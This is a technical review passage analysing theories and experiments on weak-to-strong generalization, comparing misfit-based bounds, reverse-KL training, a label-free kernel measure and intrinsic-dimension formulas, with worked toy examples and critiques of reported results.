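In the main synthetic experiments, Charikar and colleagues used a randomly initialized five-layer network to turn 8 input numbers into 16 features, and each true task was a random linear function of these features. They pretrained a two-layer weak model and an eight-layer strong model on 10 such tasks, then froze both representations and ran the weak-to-strong protocol on 100 new tasks. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit when they gave the strong model the true features, when it had to learn them, and when they built both representations by adding random noise to the weights of the network that produces the true features, with a standard deviation five times as large for the weak model.

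They also added a tanh, ReLU or sigmoid function after the linear head, which makes the class of heads non-convex, and the gain still tracked the misfit closely. So convexity may matter less in practice than my 0-or-1 example suggests, at least for heads that are a smooth or nearly smooth distortion of a linear one.

The molecular experiments used three datasets of chemical properties, ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop. The strong model was MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs. Its supervisors were two-layer networks with hidden widths from 8 to 96, pretrained for only two epochs. There were also experiments on two kinds of text. In the first, smaller BERTs supervised a BERT with 110 million parameters on essays by school students learning English, which were scored for six qualities such as grammar and cohesion. The second used French reviews of public services, with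 eight smaller French models supervising one with 335 million parameters. The paper reports that the plots for the text tasks largely follow the same trend.

In the paper's molecular results, misfit overstated the gain in all 24 combinations of dataset and supervisor, since the student's average error was always higher than the weak error minus the misfit. The paper nonetheless summarizes these results by saying that misfit accurately characterizes the gain. The overstatement was small on Lipop, between 0.04 and 0.17 for student errors of 1.07 to 1.24. On ESOL it ranged from 1.1 to 3.4, with student errors of 1.4 to 3.4. Four of the eight ESOL values for weak error minus misfit were negative, as was one on FreeSolv. Squared errors can't be negative, and Charikar and colleagues conclude that the error terms in their second theorem are not negligible here.

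### Choosing a supervisor by weak error minus misfit

Even when the bound's values are wrong, it can still rank supervisors correctly. Charikar and colleagues suggest using it to choose among several supervisors by training one student on each supervisor's labels and keeping the student with the smallest weak error minus misfit. The table compares this rule with choosing the widest supervisor, which requires no measurement. I calculated the rank correlations from the averages in the paper's tables.

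| | Lipop | ESOL | FreeSolv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student error, chosen by the rule | 1.071 | 1.391 | 4.997 |
| Student error, widest supervisor | 1.071 | 1.391 | 4.783 |
| Lowest student error available | 1.071 | 1.391 | 3.840 |
| Spearman correlation of student error with the rule | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Spearman correlation of student error with supervisor width, largest first | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

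On Lipop and ESOL, the rule picked the supervisor with the best student, but that was also the widest supervisor. On FreeSolv, it picked the supervisor of width 32, whose student came fourth out of eight, while the widest supervisor's student came third. I wouldn't read much into that difference, because the error of the widest supervisor's student varied by about 2.3 across three splits of the data. Width gave a better overall ranking than the rule on two of the three datasets, and I see no evidence here that the rule beats it.

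Oddly, the rule also requires the weak error, which takes true labels to measure. Someone with a labelled test set could measure each student's error directly and wouldn't need a bound. The rule makes more sense for an overseer who knows each supervisor's error from past work but has no true labels for the inputs at hand. If there is only one supervisor and the choice is between students, the weak error is the same for all of them, so the rule reduces to picking the student with the largest misfit. This takes no true labels and would have selected student C.

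### Classification and the direction of the divergence

Most weak-to-strong experiments are about classification, where models usually train on cross-entropy and not squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to this case. They observe that the projection argument works for any Bregman divergence. A Bregman divergence comes from a strictly convex function $\psi$ and measures how far $\psi(p)$ lies above the straight-line approximation of $\psi$ at $q$:

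$$D(p,q) = \psi(p) - \psi(q) - \langle \nabla\psi(q),\, p-q\rangle$$

Choosing $\psi(p) = p^2$ gives squared error, and choosing the negative entropy gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. Cross-entropy against the true labels differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount.

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the proof requires the student to be in the first position. With realizability and a convex class of heads, a student that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$ satisfies

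$$\mathrm{CE}(y,s) \;\le\; \mathrm{CE}(y,g) - \mathrm{KL}(s\,\|\,g)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy averaged over the data. Standard training puts the supervisor first and minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s)$, known as the forward direction. Mulgund and Pabbaraju's recipe is the reverse direction.

The direction also matters for measuring the misfit. Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a 50% probability on a question, the correct probability is 10%, and the student can only express probabilities up to 10%. The student answers 10% under either loss and gains 0.37. The reverse misfit is also 0.37, but the forward misfit is 0.51. A researcher who trained with the forward loss and took its final value as the gain would overestimate the gain, even though every assumption about the student holds.

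Forward training still keeps part of the guarantee. If $s$ minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,s)$ over a convex class that contains the truth, the same small step toward $y$ shows that $\mathbb{E}[\sum_i y_i g_i/s_i] \le 1$. Because the logarithm is concave, the gain $\mathbb{E}[\sum_i y_i \log(s_i/g_i)]$ is at least $-\log 1 = 0$. The student therefore can't do worse than its supervisor, but the misfit no longer measures how much better it does.

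Ordinary classification heads don't form a convex set, though, because averaging the probabilities from two logistic classifiers generally doesn't give a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju handle this by training $k$ logistic heads on the same representation and having the student output a weighted average of their probabilities. The guarantee then holds up to an extra error of order $1/\sqrt{k}$ for yes/no questions, or $\sqrt{c/k}$ with $c$ classes, provided that regularization keeps the heads from giving probabilities too close to zero.

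They tested this with 100 heads on four text datasets, with GPT-2 as the supervisor and its medium, large and XL versions as students. Only the heads were trainable. On all four datasets, the student's test loss was lower than the supervisor's, and larger students had a higher misfit and a lower loss. On three of the datasets, accuracy never fell as student size increased. The results were similar for image models, with AlexNet supervising the same two networks as in OpenAI's experiment.

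The agreement in order is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only three students per dataset and model size would have ranked them equally well. The misfit was also consistently larger than the gain, as one would expect if the students lack some of what the supervisor knows. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute the discrepancy mainly to a failure of realizability, since even students trained on true labels had a substantial test loss. When they replaced the true labels in the evaluation with the predictions of the strong ceiling, the misfit tracked the gain much better. This supports the theorem, since the ceiling's predictions are in the student's class by construction. But it doesn't help forecast the gain, because training a ceiling requires true labels and the gain is then measured against the ceiling's predictions instead of the truth.

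For all datasets except ImageNet, the difference between misfit and gain also shrank as the number of heads $k$ rose from 1 to 100, mostly at small $k$. ImageNet has $c = 1{,}000$ classes, so $\sqrt{c/k}$ is still above 3 with 100 heads.

All these results concern the loss, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju stress that their theory guarantees nothing about accuracy. If a supervisor gives the right answer 60% probability and the student raises this to 95%, the cross-entropy falls by 0.46 and the misfit is 0.33, but accuracy stays the same. OpenAI calculated PGR from accuracy, so misfit could predict improvements in loss quite well but PGR poorly.

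### Reverse and forward losses in practice

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) independently proved the same reverse-KL inequality in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*. They also proved a version for imperfect ceilings and finite samples. Its sampling terms shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving them takes 4 times as many weak labels, compared with 16 times in the squared-error theorem.

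They also prove a limit in the other direction, which holds for either loss. The gain can't exceed a constant times the square root of the misfit, so a student that hardly disagrees with its supervisor can't improve on it much. This limit is nearly useless as a forecast because the constant is so large. It equals $\sqrt{2}/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest probability a model assigns to any answer. In their experiments $\gamma$ was 0.001, which makes the constant about 1,400. A misfit of 0.01 would allow a gain of up to about 140, but the cross-entropy loss can't exceed about 7 with that $\gamma$.

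Yao and colleagues ran their experiments on reward modelling, using the HH-RLHF and CAI-Harmless preference data and models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. In all 12 GPT-2 settings, students trained with reverse KL were more accurate than students trained with forward KL. With reverse losses, the student at least matched its supervisor in 10 of the 12. They take this as support for their theorem, but the support is indirect. The theorem ties the gain to the misfit, so it predicts how much each student should improve, and comparing two losses doesn't test that.

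Reverse losses haven't been better in every experiment, either. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned whole GPT-2 and Qwen models on the same two kinds of preference data. Reverse cross-entropy beat the standard version in all six comparisons on HH-RLHF, by 0.2 to 1.4 points, but lost in five of six on CAI-Harmless, by up to 1.1 points. If the loss that fits the theorem isn't reliably better in full fine-tuning, the theorem probably doesn't describe that setting very closely.

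### Misfit without convexity or realizability

Xu and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to the earlier theorems, which is that they don't explain why fine-tuning should find the projection of the supervisor onto the student's class. Their own inequality assumes neither convexity nor realizability. It averages over training runs, so the supervisor and the student are both random. For squared error it is

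$$\mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2] \le \mathbb{E}[(g-y)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(s-g)^2] + 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(s-\bar g)^2]}$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average prediction of all the supervisors that could have led to this student, weighted by how likely each one is. If the student predicts this average, the last term is zero and the gain is at least the misfit.

The inequality covers student C, but only with a large last term. If only one supervisor is possible, $\bar g$ is just $g$, and the last term for C is 1.34, almost four times the misfit. The bound then allows an error of up to 1.38, and the actual error is 1.24. For student B, the last term is 0.39 and the bound is 0.55, which is worse than the supervisor's 0.40, although B's actual error is only 0.16. The bound is correct for both students but doesn't distinguish the good one from the bad one in advance. Its last term also contains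 the student's true error, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

Xu and colleagues show that the last term can vanish while the misfit doesn't. They analyse a supervisor with $d$ random weights of variance $B$ and a student that fits a linear head to random features using $n < d$ weak labels. As the number of features grows, the misfit approaches $B(1 - n/d)$ and the last term approaches zero. With $B = 0.5$ and $n = d/2$, the student's gain approaches 0.25.

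This example is special because nearly everything the supervisor predicts is noise from its own training run. The average of the supervisor's weights has a bounded length while the number of weights grows, so its contribution to the predictions goes to zero. The student gains because it has too few labels to learn all of the noise. In Xu and colleagues' experiments with language models, most of the loss was bias, meaning error that remains after averaging over runs, rather than variance between runs. Averaging several supervisors, each trained on different data, still lowered the student's loss, mostly by reducing the variance.

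In the example, misfit also falls as the student gets larger, whereas Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that it rose from GPT-2 medium to XL. Larger students also disagreed more with their supervisors in OpenAI's experiments. Misfit can therefore rise or fall with student size, so a forecaster can't use rising misfit as a sign that the theory applies.

This literature seems to lack the test that would matter most for forecasting. The test would be to calculate the misfit of a linear head on frozen features for many pairs of language models, fine-tune each student fully on the same weak labels, and correlate the misfit with the gain. It should include some students with poor ceilings, because a large misfit is most misleading for them. So far, the evidence that misfit tracks the gain comes from small models with trainable heads, where the measured misfit overstated the gain whenever the student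 couldn't express the true function.

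## A label-free measure built from both models' representations

Calculating the misfit of a linear head requires weak labels, and the misfit equals the gain only if the strong ceiling is perfect. At the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Xue and colleagues proposed a measure that uses neither true nor weak labels. It compares the kernel matrices of the two pretrained models on the same inputs, so researchers can calculate it before fine-tuning either model. In three sets of experiments, supervisors with lower values of this measure tended to produce students with lower error.

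The measure comes from a theorem about what the student's representation contains that the supervisor's lacks. The theorem includes the true labels. The measure leaves them out so that it can be computed when they aren't available, but this also removes the information about which task the models are learning.

### Principal and non-principal parts of a representation

The theory treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear head to frozen representations, with a penalty $\beta$ on large weights. It splits each model's representation into a principal and a non-principal part. In the principal part, averages over a training sample are close to averages over the whole data distribution, so what the head learns there carries over to new inputs. The theory requires the non-principal part's kernel matrix, divided by the number of inputs $n$, to be either negligible compared with $\beta$ or close to $\gamma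 I$, a multiple of the identity matrix. In the second case, the non-principal parts of different inputs are nearly at right angles to each other.

In an invented example, a model has 10 coordinates with variance 1 and another 100 million that share a total variance of 100, and it processes 1,000 inputs. The inner product of one input's remainder with itself is about 100, and with another input's remainder it is typically about 0.01. Dividing 100 by the number of inputs gives $\gamma$ = 0.1. "Principal" refers to a few directions that each vary a lot, even if they don't hold most of the variance. Here the other 100 million coordinates hold 91% of it.

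The fingerprints still affect training. A head can use an input's fingerprint to memorize that input's label, which leaves less to learn through the principal part. This affects the principal part in the same way as raising the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta+\gamma$.

### The theorem

For each model, let $K$ be the kernel matrix of the principal part alone, calculated on the $n$ inputs that the student will train on. Xue and colleagues define

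$$P = \tfrac1n K\left(\tfrac1n K + (\beta+\gamma) I\right)^{-1}$$

and write $P_w$ for the weak supervisor's version and $P_s$ for the strong student's. Along an eigenvector of $K/n$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, $P$ multiplies a label vector by $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta+\gamma)$. With $\beta+\gamma$ = 0.1, that factor is 0.91 for an eigenvalue of 1, 0.5 for 0.1 and 0.09 for 0.01. So $P$ is a softened projection, which nearly preserves the label patterns a model represents strongly and shrinks the others toward zero.

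The argument then takes three steps, with $y$ for the true labels of the student's training inputs:

1. The weak supervisor learns from true labels on the other half of the data. Its principal part behaves alike on both halves, so its predictions for the student's inputs are approximately $P_w y$, and its errors are $(I-P_w)y$.
2. The student and the strong ceiling train on the same inputs, with labels that differ by exactly these errors. A linear head's predictions are linear in its labels, so the two models differ by whatever the student learns from $(I-P_w)y$.
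3. Only the student's principal part matters on new inputs, and the part of the errors it can learn there is $P_s(I-P_w)y$.

The mean squared difference between the predictions of student and ceiling, which the paper calls the prediction gap, is therefore

$$\text{prediction gap} \approx \left\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\,y \right\rVert^2$$

with an error that vanishes for large samples. The formula for linear students in the section on evidence scores has the same structure but needs an actual supervisor's predictions $g$. Here $P_w y$ takes their place.

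Unlike true-label scores, the theorem's quantity $P_s(I-P_w)y$ can also differ between two supervisors with the same accuracy, because one may make errors that the student can express while the other doesn't.

### A toy example in which overfitting does no harm

Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a case that one can solve by hand. The true answer $y$ is a number drawn from a standard normal distribution. The strong model's first coordinate is $y$ itself. The weak model's first coordinate is

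$$q = \sqrt{\eta}\,y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta$$

where $\zeta$ is independent noise with variance 1 and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of $q$'s variance that comes from the answer. All other coordinates in both models are high-dimensional random noise of the fingerprint kind.

The best prediction of $y$ from $q$ is $\sqrt\eta\,q$, so the supervisor predicts

$$g = \eta\,y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta$$

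The weak supervisor's error is $1-\eta$, the sum of $(1-\eta)^2$ from its shortfall in $y$ and $\eta(1-\eta)$ from the noise. The student's only principal feature is $y$, which is unrelated to $\zeta$, so on new inputs the student predicts $\eta\,y$, without the noise. Its error is $(1-\eta)^2$ because it has the same shortfall as the supervisor. With $\eta = 0.6$, the weak error is 0.40 and the student's error is 0.16.

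Since the strong ceiling is nearly perfect, the gain is $(1-\eta)-(1-\eta)^2 = \eta(1-\eta)$, and the share of the gap that the student recovers is the gain divided by the weak error $\eta$.

| $\eta$ | Weak error | Student's error | Gain | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

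A better supervisor always produces a better student and a larger recovered share. But the gain peaks at $\eta$ = 0.5 and then shrinks.

In this example, the student fits the weak labels almost perfectly during training, noise included, so its training loss makes it look like a copy of its supervisor. It stores the noise in each training label along that input's own fingerprint, which is possible if the penalty is much smaller than $\gamma$. A new input's fingerprint is nearly at right angles to all the stored ones, so the memorized noise hardly affects the student's prediction for that input. By a rough calculation, the remaining effect is about $\eta(1-\eta)\,n/d$ in mean squared error, where $d$ is the number of noise coordinates. With 1,000 inputs and 100 million coordinates, that is about two millionths.

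Fitting noisy labels this closely without losing accuracy on new inputs is known as benign overfitting. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* showed earlier that it can happen with a weak supervisor's labels, under specific assumptions about the distribution of features and labels. Xue and colleagues give a more general condition, which requires that the student can memorize through its fingerprints, the ceiling is nearly perfect, and $P_s(I-P_w)y$ is smaller than the weak error. The student then beats its supervisor by the difference between those last two quantities, however closely it fits the weak labels.

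The student learns errors that lie along its principal directions and repeats them on new inputs. On OpenAI's language benchmarks, students lost accuracy when they trained too long. If the theory applied there, the supervisors' errors would have to lie partly along directions the students represent strongly. Fine-tuning the whole network could also have changed the representation, which the theory doesn't cover.

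The misfit theorem concerns new inputs, so the student's near-zero misfit on its training inputs doesn't contradict it. On new inputs, the supervisor and the student differ only by the noise, so the misfit is $\eta(1-\eta)$. This equals the gain, as *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* predicts for a linear head with a perfect ceiling.

### Removing the labels

To use the theorem without an answer key, Xue and colleagues bound the prediction gap with a quantity that doesn't contain $y$. A matrix stretches some vectors more than others, and its operator norm is the largest factor by which it stretches any of them. So

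$$\text{prediction gap} \le C\,\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert_{op}^2$$

up to the same vanishing error, where $C$ is the mean squared label, a constant for a given dataset. The measure is $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\rVert_{op}$, and a lower value should mean a student closer to its ceiling.

The bound is a worst case over all possible labellings of the inputs. It equals the prediction gap only if the true labels follow the one pattern that the student represents and the supervisor misses most completely. Otherwise the gap is smaller, often by a lot. In the toy example with $\eta$ = 0.6, the bound is 0.40, which is the supervisor's error, and the gap is 0.16.

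A second bound, which is tighter when the ceiling's error is small, uses $\lVert P_s(I-P_w)P_s\rVert_{op}$ plus a term for that error. In the toy example it gives exactly 0.16. But if $P_s$ and $P_w$ are exact projections, the second norm is the square of the first, so the two norms rank models identically. That is probably why Xue and colleagues found them about equally predictive.

The operator norm measures the worst case, so it can be the same for students with different errors, as it is for students A and B from the section on evidence scores. Their true labels are $u_1$, and their supervisor predicts $0.6\,u_1 + 0.49\,u_2$, exactly as a supervisor with the single feature $0.77\,u_1 + 0.63\,u_2$ would. (This is the toy example with $\eta$ = 0.6 on four inputs, with $u_2$ as the noise.) Student A has the features $u_1$ and $u_2$, and student B has $u_1$ and $u_3$. With exact projections,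 the labelled quantity equals each student's actual error, 0.40 for A and 0.16 for B, while the operator norm is 1 for both.

For student B, the worst labelling is $u_3$. The supervisor's feature is unrelated to $u_3$, so if the true answers had been $u_3$, the supervisor would have predicted 0 everywhere. B would have copied this and had an error of 1, although its ceiling would have been perfect. The four inputs and the two representations don't indicate whether the task is $u_1$ or $u_3$, so a label-free measure has to give the same value for both.

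Averaging over all labellings instead of taking the worst one doesn't help. For random labels of the same size, the average prediction gap is 0.25 for A and 0.35 for B, the reverse of their order on this task. A's features include the supervisor's feature, so on a typical task the supervisor can teach A more of what A is able to learn. On this task, the same overlap lets A copy the supervisor's mistake.

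The norm is 1 whenever the projections are exact and the student has more principal directions than the supervisor, because the student can then always express some labelling that the supervisor misses entirely. Large pretrained models generally encode more than small ones, so the measure can distinguish between supervisors only because $P_s$ and $P_w$ are softened, or because the researcher keeps few of the student's directions.

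Softening can also separate A from B. Suppose each student's second feature has a tenth of the variance of $u_1$, with eigenvalues of 0.1 and 1, and $\beta+\gamma$ = 0.1 for the students. The norm is then 0.69 for A and 0.58 for B, and their errors are 0.27 and 0.21, so the measure now identifies the better student. This happens because $u_3$, which the supervisor misses, is now a minor pattern for student B and no longer determines the maximum. In practice, the measure indicates how well the supervisor covers the student's most prominent features, which is informative about a task if the task depends on those features.

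### The experiments

The theory requires the true principal part of each representation, which depends on the whole data distribution. Xue and colleagues approximate it by keeping only directions whose variance is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest. They also replace $\beta+\gamma$ with a single number, because early stopping and the choice of optimizer also act like a penalty. All weak supervisors in an experiment share the same two settings, $\alpha$ and this number, while the strong model has its own pair.

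| Strong model | Weak supervisors | Tasks | Trained part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop (chemical properties) | linear head |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Justice and Commonsense (yes/no moral judgements) | linear classifier |
| Qwen-7B | 28 language models, from about 61 to 774 million parameters | SciQ, Amazon Polarity and CosmosQA | whole model |

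The first experiment uses the same strong model and chemical datasets as Charikar and colleagues' work on misfit, but with more supervisors. All 150 supervisors have two layers, and they vary in width (64, 128 or 256) and pretraining (1 to 50 epochs). In the second experiment, the models turn a text into a vector, and the supervisors range from compact transformers to a method that averages ready-made word vectors. The third follows OpenAI's protocol and code on its three datasets and fine-tunes every weight for one epoch, which is well outside what the theory covers.

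With full fine-tuning, it isn't clear which activations to use. Xue and colleagues normalized the activations from each layer and joined them into one long vector. Using only the last layer, as most probes do, gave worse results, which agrees with the finding from OpenAI's probes that full fine-tuning rearranges that layer's activations. Finding the principal directions of such long vectors would have taken a lot of computation, so the team kept the individual coordinates with the highest variance instead.

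In each experiment, the team ran the weak-to-strong protocol with every supervisor and correlated the student's test error with the measure. The team reports high Spearman correlations for both regression and classification, with trainable heads and with full fine-tuning. For the third experiment, it also repeated the calculation with many other settings, and the lowest correlation was still about 0.6 on each of the three datasets. If the 28 supervisors were independent, a correlation that high would arise by chance with probability below 0.001.

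The 28 models aren't fully independent. Seven belong to the LaMini family and another six are multilingual versions of T5, so the effective sample is somewhat smaller. The problem is more serious in the molecular experiment. If the 50 pretraining lengths at each width are snapshots of a single run, the 150 supervisors come from only three runs, and both the measure and the student's error probably improve with training time. Training time also confounds the checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues.

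The result for Qwen-7B is the strongest evidence so far that a calculation on pretrained models can forecast something about weak-to-strong training. The test used finished models from several families, with fully fine-tuned students. Misfit has not been tested in a comparable way.

### Model size, dimension and the supervisor's accuracy

Xue and colleagues partly address the concern that the measure could simply reflect parameter count. In their molecular experiment, some supervisors of width 64 produced better students than some of width 128, probably because they had pretrained for longer, and the measure ranked them accordingly. On CosmosQA, they compared the measure with two simpler predictors, the length of the activation vector and the number of principal coordinates kept. Among supervisors with vectors of at most 8,000 values, both simple predictors correlated poorly with the student's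 error, while the measure's correlation stayed strong. The other two datasets showed the same pattern, with a limit of 10,000 for SciQ.

However, the paper limits its claim that dimension is uninformative to smaller supervisors, and larger supervisors usually produce better students. So the measure seems to help distinguish small models where size can't, but part of the main correlation may reflect size.

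The more important baseline is the supervisor's own accuracy, which the paper doesn't include. In the toy example, the squared operator norm equals the weak error, $1-\eta$, so the measure and the weak error rank supervisors identically and both predict the student's error perfectly. Something similar could be happening in the experiments. A supervisor that represents the student's main features well will often be accurate on the task, and accurate supervisors usually produce accurate students. The measure would then correlate with the student's error even if it carried no information about which errors the student copies.

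Estimating weak accuracy requires labels, but holding out some of the supervisor's own training labels would be enough. The useful test is therefore whether the measure still predicts the student's error among supervisors of similar accuracy. This test could use the existing runs, which already include a fine-tuned supervisor for every student.

Xue and colleagues correlate the measure with the student's error, not with the gain or PGR. As the norm decreases in the toy example, the student's error always falls and PGR always rises, but the gain rises and then falls. The reported correlations therefore support using the measure to choose a supervisor, but not to forecast how much the student will outperform that supervisor.

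### Settings chosen after the results

The molecular experiment used $\alpha$ = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.1 for both models throughout. In the Qwen-7B experiment, however, Xue and colleagues tried two values of $\alpha$ and seven penalties for each model, 98 combinations in all, and reported the best result for each dataset.

Picking the best combination of settings requires the students' actual errors, and therefore true labels and finished training runs. So although the measure is calculated without labels, a forecaster without them would not get the headline correlations for this experiment. The worst case of about 0.6 is the safer number for a forecaster who has to fix the settings in advance. It also shows that the correlation isn't a product of the search. Choosing the settings on two of the datasets and testing them on the third would give a fairer estimate without new training.

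In the experiment with embedding models, the team kept directions whose variance was at least 0.1% of the largest for the supervisors and 5% for the student, and used a penalty 100 times larger for the student. In a separate check, it tried three values for each of the four settings. Most combinations gave a positive correlation, though some gave a noticeably lower one. The reported settings are at the edge of the range tested, with the lowest values for the supervisors and the highest for the student.

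The paper gives no reason for this, but the argument about the number of directions suggests one. These settings leave the student with few directions but keep nearly everything the supervisors represent. Otherwise, the student would often have more directions than the supervisor, and the norm would be close to its maximum for every supervisor. Suppose the student's largest eigenvalue is 1. With the reported settings, every direction it keeps has an eigenvalue of at least 0.05, so its factor $\lambda/(\lambda+\beta+\gamma)$ is at least 0.05/0.06, or 0.83. Any supervisor with fewer directions than the student then has a norm between 0.83 and 1. Rankings within that narrow range could easily change with the settings.

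The penalty also affects the outcome of training. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse linear regression with a penalty on large weights for both teacher and student. They prove that a student can compensate for a teacher whose penalty was too small. Two experiments with identical representations can therefore have different gains solely because their penalties differ. The measure accounts for this only if the researcher knows the effective penalty, which the training recipe doesn't directly specify. In the molecular experiment, for instance, the supervisors' heads were trained without an explicit penalty and the student's head with a penalty of 0.1, but the measure used 0.1 for both.

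### Choosing among students

Each experiment has a single strong model, so none tests whether the measure can pick the best student for a given supervisor. There are theoretical reasons to doubt that it can. The four-input example illustrates them with two students of the same supervisor, student C from the section on misfit and a new student D that has only the feature $u_1$.

| Student | Features | Operator norm | Prediction gap | Ceiling's error | Student's error |
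| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $u_1, u_2$ | 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| B | $u_1, u_3$ | 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| C | $u_2, u_3$ | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 1.24 |
| D | $u_1$ | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |

B and D behave identically on this task, but B's extra feature raises its norm from 0.63 to 1. With exact projections, adding features to a student can never lower the norm. The measure therefore tends to favour students with few features. A student with no features would have a perfect score of 0 even though it would learn nothing.

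Even the labelled quantity fails for student C. C's ceiling is so poor that its prediction gap is smaller than A's, although its error is three times as large. In all three experiments only the supervisor varies, so the ceiling stays the same and this problem doesn't arise. The measure is probably best suited to comparing supervisors.

The measure also requires the supervisor's activations, which are not available when the supervisor is a human. To use it when humans supervise a stronger model, which is the situation the experiment is meant to represent, someone would first have to build a model of the human's judgement and use that model's representation instead.

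Xue and colleagues suggest making the measure more specific to a task by using directions in language models' activations that researchers have found to correspond to concepts such as honesty or power-seeking. If one calculated the measure from those directions alone, the worst case would cover only labellings related to the concept. In the four-input example, restricting the labels to $u_1$ would give 0.63 for student A and 0.40 for student B, which is the right order. But finding such a direction for a new task usually takes some labelled examples, so the forecast would no longer be entirely label-free.

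## Measures of how differently the two models err

Xue and colleagues' measure is lowest when the supervisor represents everything that is prominent in the student's representations. Two other proposals start from nearly the opposite idea, that a student gains more when its features or its mistakes differ from the supervisor's. A third proposal identifies inputs that both models can handle, but for different reasons.

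### Intrinsic dimension and shared directions

The theory in *Discrepancies are Virtue* assumes that both models have good enough features for the task, and that the supervisor errs only because the true labels it learned from contain random noise. It treats fine-tuning as fitting a linear layer, with no penalty on large weights, to features that vary along relatively few directions. The number of those directions is the model's intrinsic dimension, $d_w$ for the supervisor and $d_s$ for the student.

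A third number, the correlation dimension $d_{s\wedge w}$, measures how much the two sets of directions overlap. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them. It is 0 if every direction in one set is perpendicular to every direction in the other, and it equals the smaller of $d_s$ and $d_w$ if one set contains the other.

Suppose the supervisor trains on $n$ true labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and the student on $N$ weak labels. Write $V_w$ for the part of the supervisor's error that comes from the noise, $V_s$ for the same part of the student's error, and $r = d_{s\wedge w}/d_w$ for the overlap as a share of the supervisor's directions. For Gaussian features,

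$$V_w = \frac{\sigma^2 d_w}{n-d_w-1}, \qquad V_s = V_w\left(r + (1-r)\,\frac{d_s}{N}\right)$$

The supervisor's noise error spreads over all of its $d_w$ directions. In the shared directions, the student copies this error in full, and more weak labels don't help. In the other directions, the supervisor's errors act like random label noise, which the student averages out as $N$ grows. In the paper's example, both models recognize the make of a car, the supervisor from the design of the body and the student from the logo. Errors in reading the design have little to do with the logo, so the student can't easily learn them.

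With $d_s$ = 100, $d_w$ = 200 and $N$ = 1,000, a student that shares 10 directions with its supervisor keeps 29/200 of the supervisor's noise error, or about 15%. A student that shares 90 keeps about half. If both models can express the truth exactly, PGR measured by error is at least 85% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to calculate all three dimensions, but the formula only forecasts the gain if noise causes most of the supervisor's error, and checking that takes labels. If that assumption fails, the recommendation can reverse. For example, a student might have 100 directions and two possible supervisors 200 each. The first supervisor's directions include all of the student's. The second's include only 10 of them, and the student's other 90 are at right angles to the supervisor's. Xue and colleagues' operator norm is near 0 for the first supervisor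 and near 1 for the second, so it favours the first, while the variance formula favours the second.

The two theories disagree because they attribute the supervisor's errors to different causes. In Xue and colleagues' theory, the supervisor errs where its features miss something, and the student inherits the gap. In the intrinsic-dimension theory, the features miss nothing important and the errors come from noise. Xu and colleagues found that most of the loss in language models was bias, which counts against the noise explanation for those models.

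In the four-input example, the correlation dimension is 1 for student A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The formula would therefore favour C, which lacks the necessary features and is by far the worst of the three.

### Testing the variance formula

In a synthetic regression task with $d_s$ = 100 and $d_w$ = 200, the measured errors followed the formula. With 10 shared directions, the student beat both its supervisor and a strong model trained directly on the supervisor's few true labels, given enough weak labels and a moderate number of true ones. With 90 shared directions, it beat only the supervisor. When the team lowered the noise to about the size of the error from missing features, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

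This confirms the algebra, but the task contains almost nothing to learn. The true function is a random combination of 20,000 coordinates, of which only 300 have any effect, and its variance is about 0.0003, against noise of 0.01. With 1,000 true labels, the supervisor's noise error would be about 0.0025, and always predicting zero would have about an eighth of that error. The gain in such a task comes almost entirely from removing noise.

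The tests on real data have a different problem. Two networks usually have feature vectors of different lengths, so the angles between their directions aren't defined. The team got around this by placing a random matrix between the two sets of directions, but that matrix is unrelated to either model and scrambles whatever alignment exists. In the main test, five ResNet image models supervised CLIP-B32 on estimating people's ages from photographs. CLIP-B32 has 768 features and an intrinsic dimension of 443. The last column gives the product of the two intrinsic dimensions divided by the smaller feature count.

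| Supervisor | Features | Intrinsic dimension | Reported correlation dimension | Product ÷ smaller feature count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 194 | 167.64 | 167.86 |
| ResNet34 | 512 | 150 | 129.97 | 129.79 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 522 | 301.06 | 301.10 |
| ResNet101 | 2,048 | 615 | 354.52 | 354.75 |
| ResNet152 | 2,048 | 589 | 339.90 | 339.75 |

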